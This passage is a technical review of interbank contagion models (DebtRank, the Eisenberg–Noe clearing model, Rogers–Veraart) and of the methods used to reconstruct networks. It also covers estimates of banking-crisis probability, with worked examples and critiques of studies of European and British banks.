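Here hᵢ(t) is the share of its original equity that bank i has lost by round t, and a value of 1 means default. Λᵢⱼ is bank i's claim on bank j divided by bank i's equity, and these ratios form the interbank leverage matrix. The square bracket contains only the debtor's latest loss, so lenders don't count the same loss twice.

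In the five-bank network, the centre has equity of 10 and owes 10 to each of four outer banks with equity of 5. Each outer bank's claim is twice its equity, so its entry in the matrix is 2. Suppose the centre's outside assets lose 5, which is half the centre's equity. Each outer bank then loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 times its equity, which is all of it. Together the five banks lose 25 of their 30 in equity.

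In the clearing model the banks together lose only 5, because the centre still has 145 to cover debts of 140 and pays everyone in full. DebtRank multiplies the initial loss by 5 because the centre owes other banks four times its equity, so each 1 it loses costs its creditors another 4, until they have no equity left. If the centre later repays its loans, the outer banks will recover the 20 they wrote off, but that may be too late for a bank that has to satisfy its regulator or its own lenders now.

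After a shock of 80, both models give a loss of 30, because the centre's default then wipes out the outer banks' equity in the clearing model too.

### When small losses keep growing

Losses can also pass back and forth between banks. Banks X and Y from the clearing example each have equity of 5 and owe each other 20, so both entries in their matrix are 4. If X loses 1 per cent of its equity, Y loses 4 per cent, X loses another 16 per cent and Y another 64 per cent. X defaults in the next round, then Y. An initial loss of 0.05 has destroyed their combined equity of 10. If X and Y owed each other only 4, the entries would be 0.8, so each loss would be four fifths of the one before and the total would be 0.25, five times the first loss.

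The largest eigenvalue of the matrix measures this growth for a whole network. Once the pattern of losses has settled, each round equals the previous one multiplied by this eigenvalue, which is 4 or 0.8 for X and Y. Bardoscia and colleagues show that losses die out if it is below 1. If it is above 1, even a tiny initial loss causes at least one default, provided that the loss reaches the banks whose mutual debts drive the growth. A defaulted bank drops out of the matrix, and the eigenvalue for the remaining banks may be below 1, so the cascade can stop before every bank has failed.

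Bardoscia and colleagues suggest that regulators could monitor the eigenvalue to see whether a banking system is becoming unstable. Caccioli loosely describes it as a generalisation of leverage to a whole network. But the eigenvalue is a poor guide to the size of a particular loss. It is 0 in the five-bank network, because the outer banks owe nothing to other banks and losses cannot circulate, yet the links multiply a shock of 5 by five.

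Bardoscia and colleagues applied the rule to 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013, using 100 estimated networks for each year. When all the banks' outside assets fell by 0.5 per cent, the amplification factor ranged from about 3 in normal periods to 6 in the crisis. In 2008, this shock brought losses close to their maximum, but similar losses in 2013 took a shock five times as large. The fuller version gave losses 1.3 times as large in 2008, and 1.7 times as large in 2013, as the original DebtRank, in which each bank passes on distress only once.

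Krause, Štefančić and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling systemic risk*, used data on the actual loans between 53 banks in the Italian interbank market in 1999 and found a smaller amplification factor, about 1.9. When they rearranged the loans to make amplification as low or as high as possible, keeping each bank's total lending and borrowing fixed, the factor only ranged from 1.80 to 2.25. The range is narrow because the first two rounds of DebtRank losses after a uniform shock depend only on each bank's totals. Who lent to whom matters from the third round on, when losses are already small if the eigenvalue is well below 1.

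The Italian data did not identify the banks, however, so Krause and colleagues had to simulate each bank's equity. They set it at around 1.25 times the bank's interbank lending or borrowing, whichever was larger. A typical bank's claims on other banks were therefore at most about 80 per cent of its equity, which makes an eigenvalue above 1 unlikely. The result shows that the pattern of loans matters little in a stable system, but it is weak evidence that the Italian system was stable.

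### Five models on the same 50 banks

Visentin and colleagues compared five models on the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union, for every quarter from the end of 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. Since the loans between these banks are confidential, they simulated 1,000 possible networks per quarter and reported the median loss. The models were:

- The clearing model.
- The Rogers–Veraart model, a 2013 extension of the clearing model in which a defaulting bank loses a fixed fraction of its assets to bankruptcy costs before it pays its creditors.
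- A default cascade with a fixed recovery rate, much like Furfine's method.
- The original DebtRank, which they call acyclic.
- The fuller version by Bardoscia and colleagues, which they call cyclic.

Whatever the network or the shock, total equity losses in the clearing model provably never exceed those in the Rogers–Veraart model, which never exceed those in cyclic DebtRank. The Rogers–Veraart model adds bankruptcy costs to the clearing model, and these can only reduce what a defaulting bank pays. Its losses are no greater than cyclic DebtRank's because a lender loses nothing on a solvent debtor and at most its whole claim on a failed one, whereas in cyclic DebtRank it loses something on any weakened debtor and everything on a failed one.

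That last step requires DebtRank to have zero recovery. With a positive recovery rate, the ordering can fail, as the five-bank network shows:

| Rule | Equity lost after a shock of 5 | After 24 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing model | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| Rogers–Veraart, 20% of a failed bank's assets destroyed | 5 | 21.2 | 30 |
| Default cascade, no recovery | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Cyclic DebtRank, no recovery | 25 | 30 | 30 |
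| Cyclic DebtRank, 60% recovery | 13 | 26 | 26 |

After a shock of 80, DebtRank with 60 per cent recovery gives a smaller loss than the clearing model, in which creditors recover 50 per cent. A researcher who chooses a high recovery rate therefore cannot treat the DebtRank figure as a worst case.

The original DebtRank has no fixed place in the ordering, because a bank that has already passed on a small loss cannot pass on a larger one later. Visentin and colleagues give an example in which a bank first loses two thirds of its equity and then defaults. Its creditor writes off 10 of a loan of 15 in the original DebtRank, but all 15 in a default cascade. They report that the original DebtRank gave higher losses than the default cascade in all their simulated European networks, but also that they routinely saw the opposite when shocks were large enough, so the first statement probably applies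 only to modest shocks.

When every bank's outside assets lost 1 per cent, the clearing model's second-round losses were negligible in every quarter, including those of the 2008 crisis. The Rogers–Veraart model showed some second-round losses, but only in the worst periods, early 2009 and the sovereign debt crisis of 2012–13. Both versions of DebtRank gave higher losses throughout, and these rose in the years before the crisis and fell afterwards. Visentin and colleagues regard this pattern as an advantage for a supervisor who wants a warning. But the first-round loss from a fixed percentage shock also rises with leverage, and they do not test whether DebtRank would have given an earlier or clearer warning than leverage alone.

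They illustrate the gap with a chain of four banks with total equity of 35. The first bank loses 8, which is 3 more than its equity. The system then loses 16 per cent of its equity in the clearing model and 64 per cent in the original DebtRank. They report an even higher DebtRank loss, 79 per cent, if the first bank owes the same total directly to three creditors. This seems to be a mistake, because each creditor would have to lose 7.5 on a loan of 5. At the 50 per cent recovery rate that their chain implies, the correct figure is 36 per cent, so the example doesn't support their claim that DebtRank makes this star-shaped network more dangerous than the chain.

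The disagreement between the models also depends on the size of the shock. For one simulated network from the second quarter of 2010, Visentin and colleagues found three ranges:

- Below a shock of 1.5 per cent, almost no bank defaulted, so only the two DebtRank models produced second-round losses.
- Between 1.5 and 3 per cent, the results of the three default-based models depended strongly on the network, because much hinged on whether certain well-connected banks failed.
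- Above 3 per cent, all the models gave roughly the same second-round losses, since most banks had already failed in the first round.

These thresholds are low because the banks had little equity. If a bank's outside assets are 50 times its equity, any shock to those assets above 2 per cent makes it fail even without contagion. Better-capitalised banks would have higher thresholds, so the models would disagree over a wider range of shocks.

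Visentin and colleagues conclude that default-based models need complete network data to give reasonably accurate loss figures in the middle range. *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017) seems to contradict this. It applies the clearing model to European banks in 2011 with 1,000 simulated networks. The same nine banks defaulted in every network, and additional banks failed in only three. But the surviving banks can still lose different amounts from one network to the next. The result also covers a single scenario, and network details matter most when a shock leaves important banks close to default.

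The models converge after large shocks because a bank can lose its equity only once, so losses from different sources overlap. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) finds that, in an estimated network of 19 banks, two simultaneous failures cause smaller DebtRank losses than the sum of the losses from each failure alone. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) similarly finds that adding up the DebtRank losses from each kind of exposure between euro-area banks tends to give a larger total than one calculation on all of them together. The bank with the largest impact also differs between long-term loans and holdings of one another's securities, so even a ranking depends on which exposures the data include.

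Visentin and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to what creditors know. In their interpretation, the clearing model suits a world in which payments are certain and everyone knows all the debts, while DebtRank suits one in which creditors are unsure whom to trust. They argue that better data and binding arrangements for settling debts could therefore reduce losses in a crisis. This is plausible, but their models do not include what creditors know. The comparison shows that different valuation rules give different losses, but the claim that better information would make creditors switch rules remains an assumption.

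### Non-linear DebtRank

Linear DebtRank sets a bank's default probability equal to the share of its equity it has lost. In the five-bank example, the centre can still cover all its debts, but DebtRank gives it a 50 per cent chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) argues that a more realistic curve of default probability against equity loss would start nearly flat and then steepen. Everyday fluctuations in equity barely change a bank's chance of default, but a small further loss can be decisive for a bank already close to failing.

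Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Distress propagation in complex networks*, use a curve with this shape:

default probability = h × e^(α(h − 1))

Here h is the share of equity that the debtor has lost, and the researcher chooses the value of α. When the default probability rises by 10 percentage points, lenders write off another 10 per cent of their original claim. If α is 0, the result is linear DebtRank. As α becomes very large, the rule approaches Furfine's method with no recovery.

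| α | Claim written off when the debtor has lost 10% of its equity | 50% | 90% | Equity lost in the five-bank network after a shock of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 18% | 74% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 7% | 60% | 7.7 |

With this rule, very small losses die out if α exceeds the natural logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. For banks X and Y with mutual debts of 20, the largest eigenvalue is 4, so α must exceed about 1.4. A larger loss can still grow because the curve steepens. If α is 2 and X loses 5 per cent of its equity, the cascade fades after X has lost about 8 per cent and Y about 5 per cent, but if X loses 20 per cent, both banks fail. The eigenvalue condition is therefore a weaker test of a system's safety here than in linear DebtRank.

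Bardoscia and colleagues applied this rule to the same 183 European banks. For 2008, low values of α led to losses of more than 90 per cent of all equity, and high values combined with small shocks led to almost none. The smaller the shock, the more abrupt the change from one outcome to the other. With α equal to 1, losses could be nearly as large as in linear DebtRank but took many more rounds to build up. Losses fell markedly between 2008 and 2013 for every value of α and every density of links they tried. The conclusion that European banks became more resilient is therefore much more secure than any estimate of what they would have lost.

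Bardoscia and colleagues leave the estimate of α to regulators and practitioners, so their study does not establish which value is right. Their description of α could also mislead someone choosing a value. They describe 1/α as the loss below which a bank passes on almost nothing, which implies that the threshold falls as α rises. In their formula, a higher α means that banks pass on less, so the threshold rises with α and approaches a complete loss of equity. A supervisor who followed the description and chose a high α to represent nervous lenders would therefore be modelling calm lenders.

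### Evidence on falling valuations

The main evidence for counting losses before default is an estimate that falling valuations caused about two thirds of counterparty losses in 2007–09. The Basel Committee (2011) published it when announcing new capital rules. Visentin and colleagues cite a figure of four fifths from the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator. A model that counts only default losses would miss most of this damage.

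These figures cover a limited set of contracts. BIS's *Counterparty credit risk in Basel III* explains that the new capital charge applies to derivatives and to securities financing transactions, in which firms borrow cash or securities against collateral. Banks revalue derivatives when a counterparty weakens, but they do not do this for ordinary interbank loans, which most of the studies above set out to model. The Basel figure also does not isolate how much of the fall in valuations came from contagion, since a general rise in the price of credit risk would reduce the value of claims on healthy and troubled counterparties alike.

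Morrison, Vasios and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Contagion in a Banking Network*, separate contagion from such common shocks using data on credit default swaps, which pay out if a named borrower defaults. The price of protection against a bank's default measures how risky investors think that bank is. Morrison and colleagues find that this price rises when firms that sold the bank protection lose money, but not when the losses are at firms that bought protection from it or have no contracts with it. This pattern is hard to explain by a shock that hits all banks, and it fits losses passing from debtors to their creditors. The effect was also large compared with that of the bank's own trading losses.

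This is good evidence that trouble at a solvent counterparty matters, but it does not show that a 10 per cent fall in a debtor's equity reduces the value of claims on it by 10 per cent, as linear DebtRank requires. Default swap prices also reflect investors' opinions about a bank, which can change well before the bank books any loss.

Doyle (2020), in *Using Network Interbank Contagion in Bank Default Prediction*, tested DebtRank against actual bank failures. He calculated DebtRank losses for about 7,000 American commercial banks in each quarter of 2009, then used them with standard measures such as profitability and capital to predict which banks would fail in the first quarter of 2010. A statistical procedure that discards weak predictors kept 7 of the 24 variables, including the DebtRank loss for the last quarter of 2009. Banks with larger DebtRank losses were more likely to fail, but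 the coefficient on the leverage capital ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its assets, was about 12 times as large.

Doyle concludes that contagion is extremely useful for predicting defaults, but his test is too weak to support that. Only about one bank in 50 failed, so he copied failed banks at random until they made up half of a sample of 1,000. The significance test treats copies of the same failure as independent evidence. He also estimated who lent to whom from each bank's totals, so his DebtRank measure may mostly reflect how much a bank lent to other banks relative to its equity, which can be calculated without a network model. He did not test a default-based model alongside DebtRank, so the result cannot show which predicts failures better.

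Default-based models are also still used when accounting hides losses. Banks can carry bonds at cost if they intend to hold them to maturity, even if the market price has fallen. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026) studies how these hidden losses could spread, using the Rogers–Veraart model, in which lenders lose money only when a debtor cannot pay. DebtRank would be harder to justify there, because lenders can hardly mark down a claim for a loss that has not reduced the debtor's reported equity.

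The choice of rule should therefore follow the type of contract. A default-based model fits loans that lenders carry at face value, and some form of DebtRank fits derivatives, though probably with weaker pass-through than the linear version. Visentin and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the six largest American banking groups' exposures to other financial firms came from derivatives traded directly between firms. Applying one rule to all these exposures would misstate the losses on roughly half of them.

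## Estimating exposures that are not observed

Whichever spreading rule modellers choose, they also need a table of exposures, and often they have only its row and column totals. Banks usually arrange loans to one another privately, so sometimes only the lender and the borrower know about them. Estimating the table from its totals is called network reconstruction.

### Maximum entropy on three banks

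The standard method, maximum entropy, spreads each bank's lending as evenly as the totals allow. Suppose three banks lend only to one another. A lends 3 in total, B lends 10 and C lends 8, while A borrows 12, B borrows 3 and C borrows 6. The method has four steps:

1. Make a first guess at each loan by multiplying the lender's total lending by the borrower's total borrowing. Set each bank's loans to itself to zero.
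2. Scale each lender's guesses so that they add up to its total lending. The guesses for A's loans are 9 to B and 18 to C, which become 1 and 2.
3. Scale the loans to each borrower so that they add up to its total borrowing. After step 2, A appears to borrow 13.07 instead of 12, so its two loans shrink by about 8 per cent.
4. Step 3 upsets the lenders' totals, so repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the totals match.

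| Loan | After step 2 | After step 3 | Maximum entropy | Fewest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1 | 3 |
| A to C | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2 | 0 |
| B to A | 6.67 | 6.12 | 6 | 4 |
| B to C | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4 | 6 |
| C to A | 6.40 | 5.88 | 6 | 8 |
| C to B | 1.60 | 1.85 | 2 | 0 |

This procedure finds the table that minimises Σ x ln(x/q) among all tables with the right totals, where x is the estimated loan, q is the first guess and the sum covers every pair of banks. That table adds the least information beyond the totals. Modellers can include what they know about particular loans in the first guess.

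Other tables fit the totals equally well. C could have lent A anything from 5 to 8, and each value determines the other five loans. In a larger system, the totals constrain the individual loans much less. With 100 banks, there are 9,900 possible loans and only 200 totals.

### Sparse and fitness-based tables

Maximum entropy usually produces a table in which every bank lends to every other, but real banks have few partners. Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, note that interbank networks often use less than 1 per cent of their possible links. Checking a borrower's credit costs money, and small banks tend to deal with a few large ones. Their alternative, minimum density, searches for the table with the fewest links that matches the totals, and favours links between large and small banks. It gives the four links in the last column of the table above, instead of six.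 In their example of seven banks, the true network has 14 links, maximum entropy produces 26 and minimum density produces 9.

The choice of table can decide which banks fail. Suppose A fails and its lenders recover nothing. The outcome depends on the equity of B and C:

| Equity of B and C | Maximum entropy | Fewest links | C lent A only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | No further failure | B and C fail | No further failure |
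| 5 and 9 | B fails | No further failure | B fails |
| 6.5 and 8.5 | No further failure | No further failure | B fails |

Maximum entropy understates contagion in the first row if the true table has the fewest links, because spreading A's debt evenly keeps C's loss below its equity. In the second row it overstates contagion, because the even split gives B a loss slightly larger than its equity.

Fitness-based methods generate many possible networks instead of one. Each bank has a "fitness" score that reflects its size in the market, and the probability of a link between banks i and j is

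z fᵢ fⱼ / (1 + z fᵢ fⱼ)

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the two banks' fitness scores, and z sets how common links are overall. If two banks have a 50 per cent chance of a link, quadrupling one bank's fitness raises the chance to 80 per cent. The modeller draws a set of links, assigns an amount to each and repeats. In the version by Cimini and colleagues, the amounts match the banks' totals only on average over many draws, so a single draw can give a bank the wrong total lending.

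Running a contagion model on all these networks gives a range of losses, but the range covers only the networks the method is likely to generate. Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstruction methods for networks*, explain that most reconstruction assumes the known part of a network is statistically representative of the rest. This assumption makes reconstruction less accurate when banks differ greatly from one another, as they usually do.

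### Tests against real exposure tables

A few countries have complete tables of interbank loans, so researchers can estimate the loans from the totals and compare the estimates with the actual loans. Mistrulli (2011), in *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market*, did this for all Italian banks. Maximum entropy tended to understate contagion, but it overstated contagion under some combinations of network structure, recovery rate and bank capital. The direction of the error also reverses in the three-bank example.

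Anand, Craig and von Peter ran a standard stress test on the German network of about 1,800 banks and on two reconstructions of it. Maximum entropy underestimated contagion and minimum density overestimated it, often by a smaller margin. They recommend using the two estimates as a range for the true extent of contagion. The true value fell within that range in Germany, but it is not guaranteed to elsewhere. For example, in the last row of the equity table, both methods predict no further failure, but B would fail if C had lent A only 5.

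The broadest comparison is by Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues (2017), in *The missing links*, and covers 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. The data were confidential, so researchers at each authority ran the same seven methods on their own tables and shared only the scores. The best method depended on the purpose:

- Minimum density was usually best at predicting which banks had links.
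- Maximum entropy was among the best at predicting the size of exposures.
- For ranking banks by DebtRank, a method that starts from the statistical relationship between banks' total lending and total borrowing came first, with maximum entropy a close second.

The first result partly reflects how sparse these networks are. In the Italian market, only about 1 per cent of possible links existed, so a table with no loans would have scored 99 per cent for accuracy. Maximum entropy did well on the Canadian network of six large banks, which was almost complete.

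Anand and colleagues infer from the third result that DebtRank depends more on the size of exposures than on the pattern of links. This fits the earlier finding from Italian data that the first two rounds of DebtRank losses after a uniform shock depend only on each bank's totals. But their ranking of methods shows which one did best in each market, not how close it came to the true order of banks. It also doesn't cover errors in simulated losses, for which the Italian and German studies remain the better evidence.

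### Nine defaults in 1,000 networks

*Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities*, by Feinstein and colleagues, uses 2011 data on the assets, capital and approximate interbank lending of 87 banks. Feinstein and colleagues assumed that each bank borrowed about as much from other banks as it lent to them, and simulated 1,000 lending networks that fitted the data. When they reduced the value of every bank's Greek exposures to zero, the same nine European banks defaulted in all 1,000 networks, and other banks defaulted in only three of them.

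This scenario made a stable default count likely. A few Greek banks had between 64 and 96 per cent of their assets in Greece, and a bank that loses that much fails whatever the other banks owe it. The simulated networks were also dense, because the method started from a 50 per cent chance of a link between any two banks. The 26 largest euro-area banking groups in the multi-country study had about 29 per cent of possible links, and Brazil's interbank market had 4 per cent. Sparser networks would have concentrated the losses on fewer lenders and might have produced more variation in the number of defaults.

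Even when the number of defaults is fixed, who bears the losses can vary. Feinstein and colleagues calculated how much less depositors and other outsiders could receive if some loans in the table were wrong but all the totals were right. Across the simulated networks, the worst case ranged from €23 billion to €162 billion, or roughly 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of what outsiders were paid. Allowing for links missing from the table roughly doubled the upper limit.

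Feinstein and colleagues compare this to whole banks' assets vanishing from society's wealth, which is misleading because the clearing model conserves losses, so bank shareholders gain whatever outsiders lose through such an error. The amounts are also uncertain, because they are extrapolated from the effect of very small errors, and an error of the size used might require some loans to be negative. The result is good evidence that the division of losses is sensitive to the table, but weak evidence of how many billions an error would shift.

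The stable count of defaults also does not carry over to other spreading rules. The study leaves out bankruptcy costs and fire sales, either of which could push a weakened lender into default. Counting only defaults also misses the losses before default, which DebtRank includes.

### What supervisors can see

Crises have often prompted better data collection. Mexico's central bank began recording banks' daily exposures, including those to foreign banks, after the peso crisis of 1994. After 2008 the G20 countries started a programme to close gaps in financial data. By the time of the multi-country study, Germany's credit register covered loans, bonds, derivatives and guarantees, and in 2015 Germany lowered the reporting threshold from €1.5 million to €1 million per group of borrowers. Canada's six largest banks reported six kinds of exposure to one another. Dutch researchers had no such reports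 for overnight loans, so they inferred the loans from payment records by matching each payment to its later repayment.

International rules now require some of this reporting. Under the Basel Committee's large-exposures standard, which took effect in 2019, banks must report every exposure worth at least 10 per cent of their core capital, as well as their 20 largest exposures. Since 2014, firms in the European Union have had to report derivatives contracts to central databases called trade repositories.

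Large-exposure reports suit default-based models better than DebtRank. Losing a claim worth less than 10 per cent of its capital cannot by itself make a healthy lender fail, so the reports include almost every link through which one bank's failure could directly cause another's. Smaller claims matter in DebtRank because they add up. Thirty claims each worth 8 per cent of a bank's equity total 2.4 times its equity, and a supervisor might see only some of them.

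Other gaps are harder to close. The law often restricts regulators to data relevant to their own jurisdiction, so they can lose track of a chain of losses when it crosses a border. Danish firms, for example, reported individual repos (loans secured on securities) with domestic institutions but only totals for repos with foreign ones. Some stress tests use data collected once a year, so the exposures may be out of date, and banks sometimes shrink their balance sheets just before a reporting date.

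Data on one type of contract can also be hard to combine with other information. Anand and colleagues had detailed British and American records of credit default swaps, but couldn't calculate DebtRank because they had no data on the firms' capital.

### Which outputs survive missing data

Missing exposure data affects upper bounds least, because Glasserman and Young's bounds can be calculated from each bank's totals alone. They had to guess one of those totals, each European bank's debts to other banks. Collecting it would improve their bound more than any reconstruction method could.

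Explaining the mechanism does not require an exposure table either, and a poor table often gives the right direction for an effect, though it may give the wrong size. The benefit of netting, for example, depends on how many banks owe each other money, and maximum entropy usually creates mutual debts between every pair of banks. In the three-bank example, netting would cancel 10 of the 21 owed under maximum entropy, but only 6 in the table with the fewest links. Netting reduces exposures in both tables, but an estimate based on maximum entropy will probably exaggerate the benefit.

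If creditors recover nothing, a supervisor can rank banks by the direct damage their failures would cause without knowing who lent to whom. A's failure, for example, costs its lenders 12 in every possible table, because 12 is its total borrowing. The ranking can change once the further failures that follow are included. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) compares the risk in an observed network with the risk expected from balance sheets, and finds that individual banks are typically more or less risky than their balance sheets imply. A reconstructed ranking can probably identify a group of banks that deserve closer supervision, but it is a poor basis for giving two similar banks different capital requirements.

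Loss forecasts lose the most accuracy when exposures are estimated, although forecasts for the whole system are more accurate than those for single banks. In *Systemic risk in interbank networks*, observed and expected risk for the whole system usually agreed, but they differed significantly after Lehman's collapse and after the European Central Bank made very large long-term loans to banks in 2012. A reconstruction that is accurate in calm years may therefore be inaccurate when supervisors most need a loss estimate.

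## Estimating the probability of rare crises

Even a supervisor with a complete table of exposures would not know how likely the initial shock is, because the shocks that matter most are rare. Suppose a country has had four banking crises in a century. The simple estimate is a 4 per cent chance of a crisis each year, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 per cent. The size of the shock is even harder to estimate, because the country has only four examples and the worst possible crisis may not be among them.

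### Substitutes for a long record

Modellers can narrow the interval by pooling the histories of many countries. With 80 crises in 20 countries over a century, the estimate is still 4 per cent a year, but the interval shrinks to between 3.2 and 5 per cent. The calculation treats every crisis as a separate event, but many countries had theirs together in 1931 and 2008, so the true uncertainty is larger. Pooling also assumes that old crises are a guide to modern banks. In *Measuring the stability of the banking system*, Covi and Škrinjarić (2025) use the German crisis of 1931, in which depositors withdrew 10 to 20 per cent of their money within 90 days, as a benchmark for British banks today. They note that about 5 per cent of the German banks' assets were easy to sell, compared with around 16 per cent for the British banks.

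Modellers can estimate a bank's default probability daily from market prices. If protection against the bank's default costs 0.6 per cent of the debt per year, and buyers expect to lose 60 per cent of their claim in a default, the price implies a default probability of about 1 per cent a year. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking a risk that tends to materialise in bad times. Modellers can also use share prices with the Merton model, in which a firm defaults if its assets become worth less than its debts. They infer the value and volatility of the assets from the share price. Both methods assume that investors judge remote risks well.

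Extreme-value methods extrapolate from the largest losses on record. The modeller picks a high threshold and fits a curve to the losses beyond it:

share of these losses that exceed the threshold by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the losses and ξ sets how slowly very large ones become rarer. The method assumes the curve keeps its shape beyond the worst recorded loss. Suppose losses exceed 2 per cent of bank assets in one year out of ten, and σ is 1 per cent. The loss that banks exceed once in a thousand years is then 6.6 per cent of assets if ξ is close to 0, about 11 per cent if it is 0.25 and 20 per cent if it is 0.5. A century of data would include only about ten losses above the threshold, which gives ξ a standard error of roughly 0.4. That is too imprecise to distinguish a loss of 6.6 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

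A modeller can also simulate defaults by a bank's borrowers, for which there is much more evidence than for defaults by banks. The modeller then has to assume how strongly the borrowers' defaults are correlated.

### A simulation of seven British banks

Covi and Škrinjarić, who work at the Bank of England but do not speak for it in this paper, take the simulation approach. They model the UK's seven major banking groups in every quarter from early 2015 to early 2024. For each quarter, the calculation runs as follows:

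1. Draw 10,000 versions of the coming year. In each, some of the companies, governments and financial firms that owe the banks money default. Defaulting firms also withdraw their deposits. Losses on household loans rise with the number of other defaults, and bank profits fall.
2. Update each bank's balance sheet and compare it with regulatory limits. A bank is in distress if its core capital is below 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (a total in which safer assets count for less) or its leverage is above 25. It is in default if the capital ratio is below 7 per cent, if leverage is above 31, or if it cannot meet withdrawals from its cash and easily sold securities.
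3. Let other firms withdraw short-term funding from banks in distress. A bank can replace lost funding in the sterling money markets, at an interest rate that rises as its capital falls.
4. Make any bank that still lacks cash, or whose leverage has risen well above its usual level, sell a slice of every security it holds. These are the model's fire sales.
5. Charge each bank for its loans to banks in default.
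6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 once. A bank's default probability is the share of the 10,000 versions in which it ends up in default.

"Default" here means breaching a regulatory limit, which a bank can do while still paying all its debts. The default probability depends heavily on the limit chosen. Raising the capital threshold from 7 to 8 per cent adds 0.27 percentage points to the average probability, about as much as all the bank responses in steps 3 to 5. At 10 per cent, the probability is more than three times as high as at 7 per cent.

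The defaults in step 1 come from a Gaussian copula. The model draws a random number from a bell curve for each borrower, and the borrower defaults if the number exceeds a threshold that depends on its default probability. The banks estimate these probabilities themselves and report them to supervisors each quarter. The random numbers are correlated, so some borrowers tend to default together.

Those correlations are probably the weakest input. Covi and Škrinjarić estimate them from the reported default probabilities of 536 groups of borrowers (four sectors in each of 134 countries), using only the 37 quarters from 2015 to 2024. With so few observations, nearly a quarter of unrelated pairs would show a correlation above 0.2 or below -0.2 by chance. The period also contains no British banking crisis. The average correlation is only 0.014, although individual pairs vary widely.

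Joint defaults become much more likely as correlation rises. If two borrowers each have a 1 per cent chance of default, the chance that both default is about 1.1 in 10,000 at a correlation of 0.014, 3.4 in 10,000 at 0.2 and 8.7 in 10,000 at 0.4. If borrowers become more correlated in a crisis than the model assumes, it will understate the worst losses.

### Why the model gives both 0.43 and 0.7 per cent

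The paper's headline result is an average one-year default probability of 0.7 per cent. Covi and Škrinjarić, in *Measuring the Stability of the Banking System*, an undated poster on the same work, also give 0.43 per cent, which they describe as one default in about 230 years. The figures do not conflict. The lower one covers steps 1 and 2 only, and the higher one includes the responses in steps 3 to 5:

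| Stage | Average default probability | Loss exceeded with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and trading losses, minus profits | 0.43% | £71 billion |
| Withdrawals and funding costs | +0.01 points | +£0.3 billion |
| Fire sales | +0.25 points | +£23 billion |
| Loans to banks in default | +0.001 points | +£0.04 billion |
| Total (components are rounded) | 0.70% | £95 billion |

The responses account for 0.26 of the 0.7 per cent, which is the "third of default risk" that Covi and Škrinjarić attribute to amplification. Almost all of it comes from fire sales. Loans between the seven banks are only about 0.01 per cent of their assets, so their failures barely affect one another directly. Covi and Škrinjarić say they use the Eisenberg–Noe approach for these loans, but their formula is Furfine's, with a preset loss rate, though the difference hardly matters with exposures this small. However,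 the model leaves out derivatives, and therefore mark-to-market losses on them.

The contribution from withdrawals may also be too low. In the model, the seven banks together had a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 10 per cent of their short-term funding in 2015, but by 2024 that threshold had fallen to 6 per cent. Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology firms, lost almost 25 per cent of its funding in one day in March 2023. It was much smaller and relied on uninsured deposits from venture capital firms, so large British banks would not necessarily lose funding as fast, but its experience shows how quickly funding can now disappear.

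The one-third figure is an average over very different years. In 2022, bank responses raised the default probability from 0.37 to 0.87 per cent. In early 2024 they lowered it slightly, because selling securities reduced leverage by more than the resulting losses raised it. Covi and Škrinjarić also ran a severe scenario, meant to resemble a 1-in-100 year, in which the default probability reached 2.5 per cent. Bank responses raised it by only about 15 per cent in this scenario, compared with 60 per cent on average. This fits the earlier finding that contagion rules matter less after a large shock. However, Covi and Škrinjarić kept correlations and loss rates at their normal levels, and acknowledge that both would be expected to rise under stress.

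In a summary of the paper, Covi and Škrinjarić translate an annual default probability of 0.7 per cent into one bank default every 143 years. That figure applies to a single average bank, not to the whole system. The average also gives most weight to the largest banks, which are safer in the model. The unweighted average is about 1.1 per cent, so a supervisor of all seven banks should expect a default among them roughly every 13 years.

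### Adding insurers

Covi and Huser (2024), in *Measuring capital at risk with financial contagion*, apply a similar method to nine British banking groups and 24 insurers, running 20,000 simulations for each quarter from late 2019 to early 2023. The data cover £4.6 trillion of loans and securities. The model includes fire sales and losses on claims against failed firms, but not withdrawals from banks or funding costs. Insurers sell securities to restore their solvency ratios or to pay customers who withdraw their money. They lose little capital when asset prices fall, because their liabilities also fall, offsetting between 84 and 98 per cent of the loss.

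In the worst 1 per cent of simulations, banks and insurers together lose £133 billion on average. Credit and trading losses are £91 billion, fire sales add £49 billion, claims on failed firms add £0.7 billion, and profits offset about £7 billion. Banks bear about 80 per cent of the total.

These losses are not directly comparable with the £95 billion for the seven banks, although both papers call their measure "conditional capital at risk". Covi and Huser report the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases, while Covi and Škrinjarić report the smallest loss in the worst 1 per cent of theirs.

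Fire sales also make up a larger share of the loss in the model with insurers, probably in part because its banks sell enough to restore their leverage in one go. In the model of seven banks, they close only 12.5 to 35 per cent of the gap in each round, unless a shortage of cash forces them to sell more. Which assets firms sell first matters even more. Covi and Huser found that fire-sale losses were 7 to 20 times larger when firms sold some of every asset than when they sold their most liquid assets first, with the largest difference in mild episodes. They argue that the first approach is more realistic in a crisis. Even so, the share of risk that comes from amplification depends heavily on an assumption about how firms sell, for which crises provide little evidence.

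### What 63 bank-years can show

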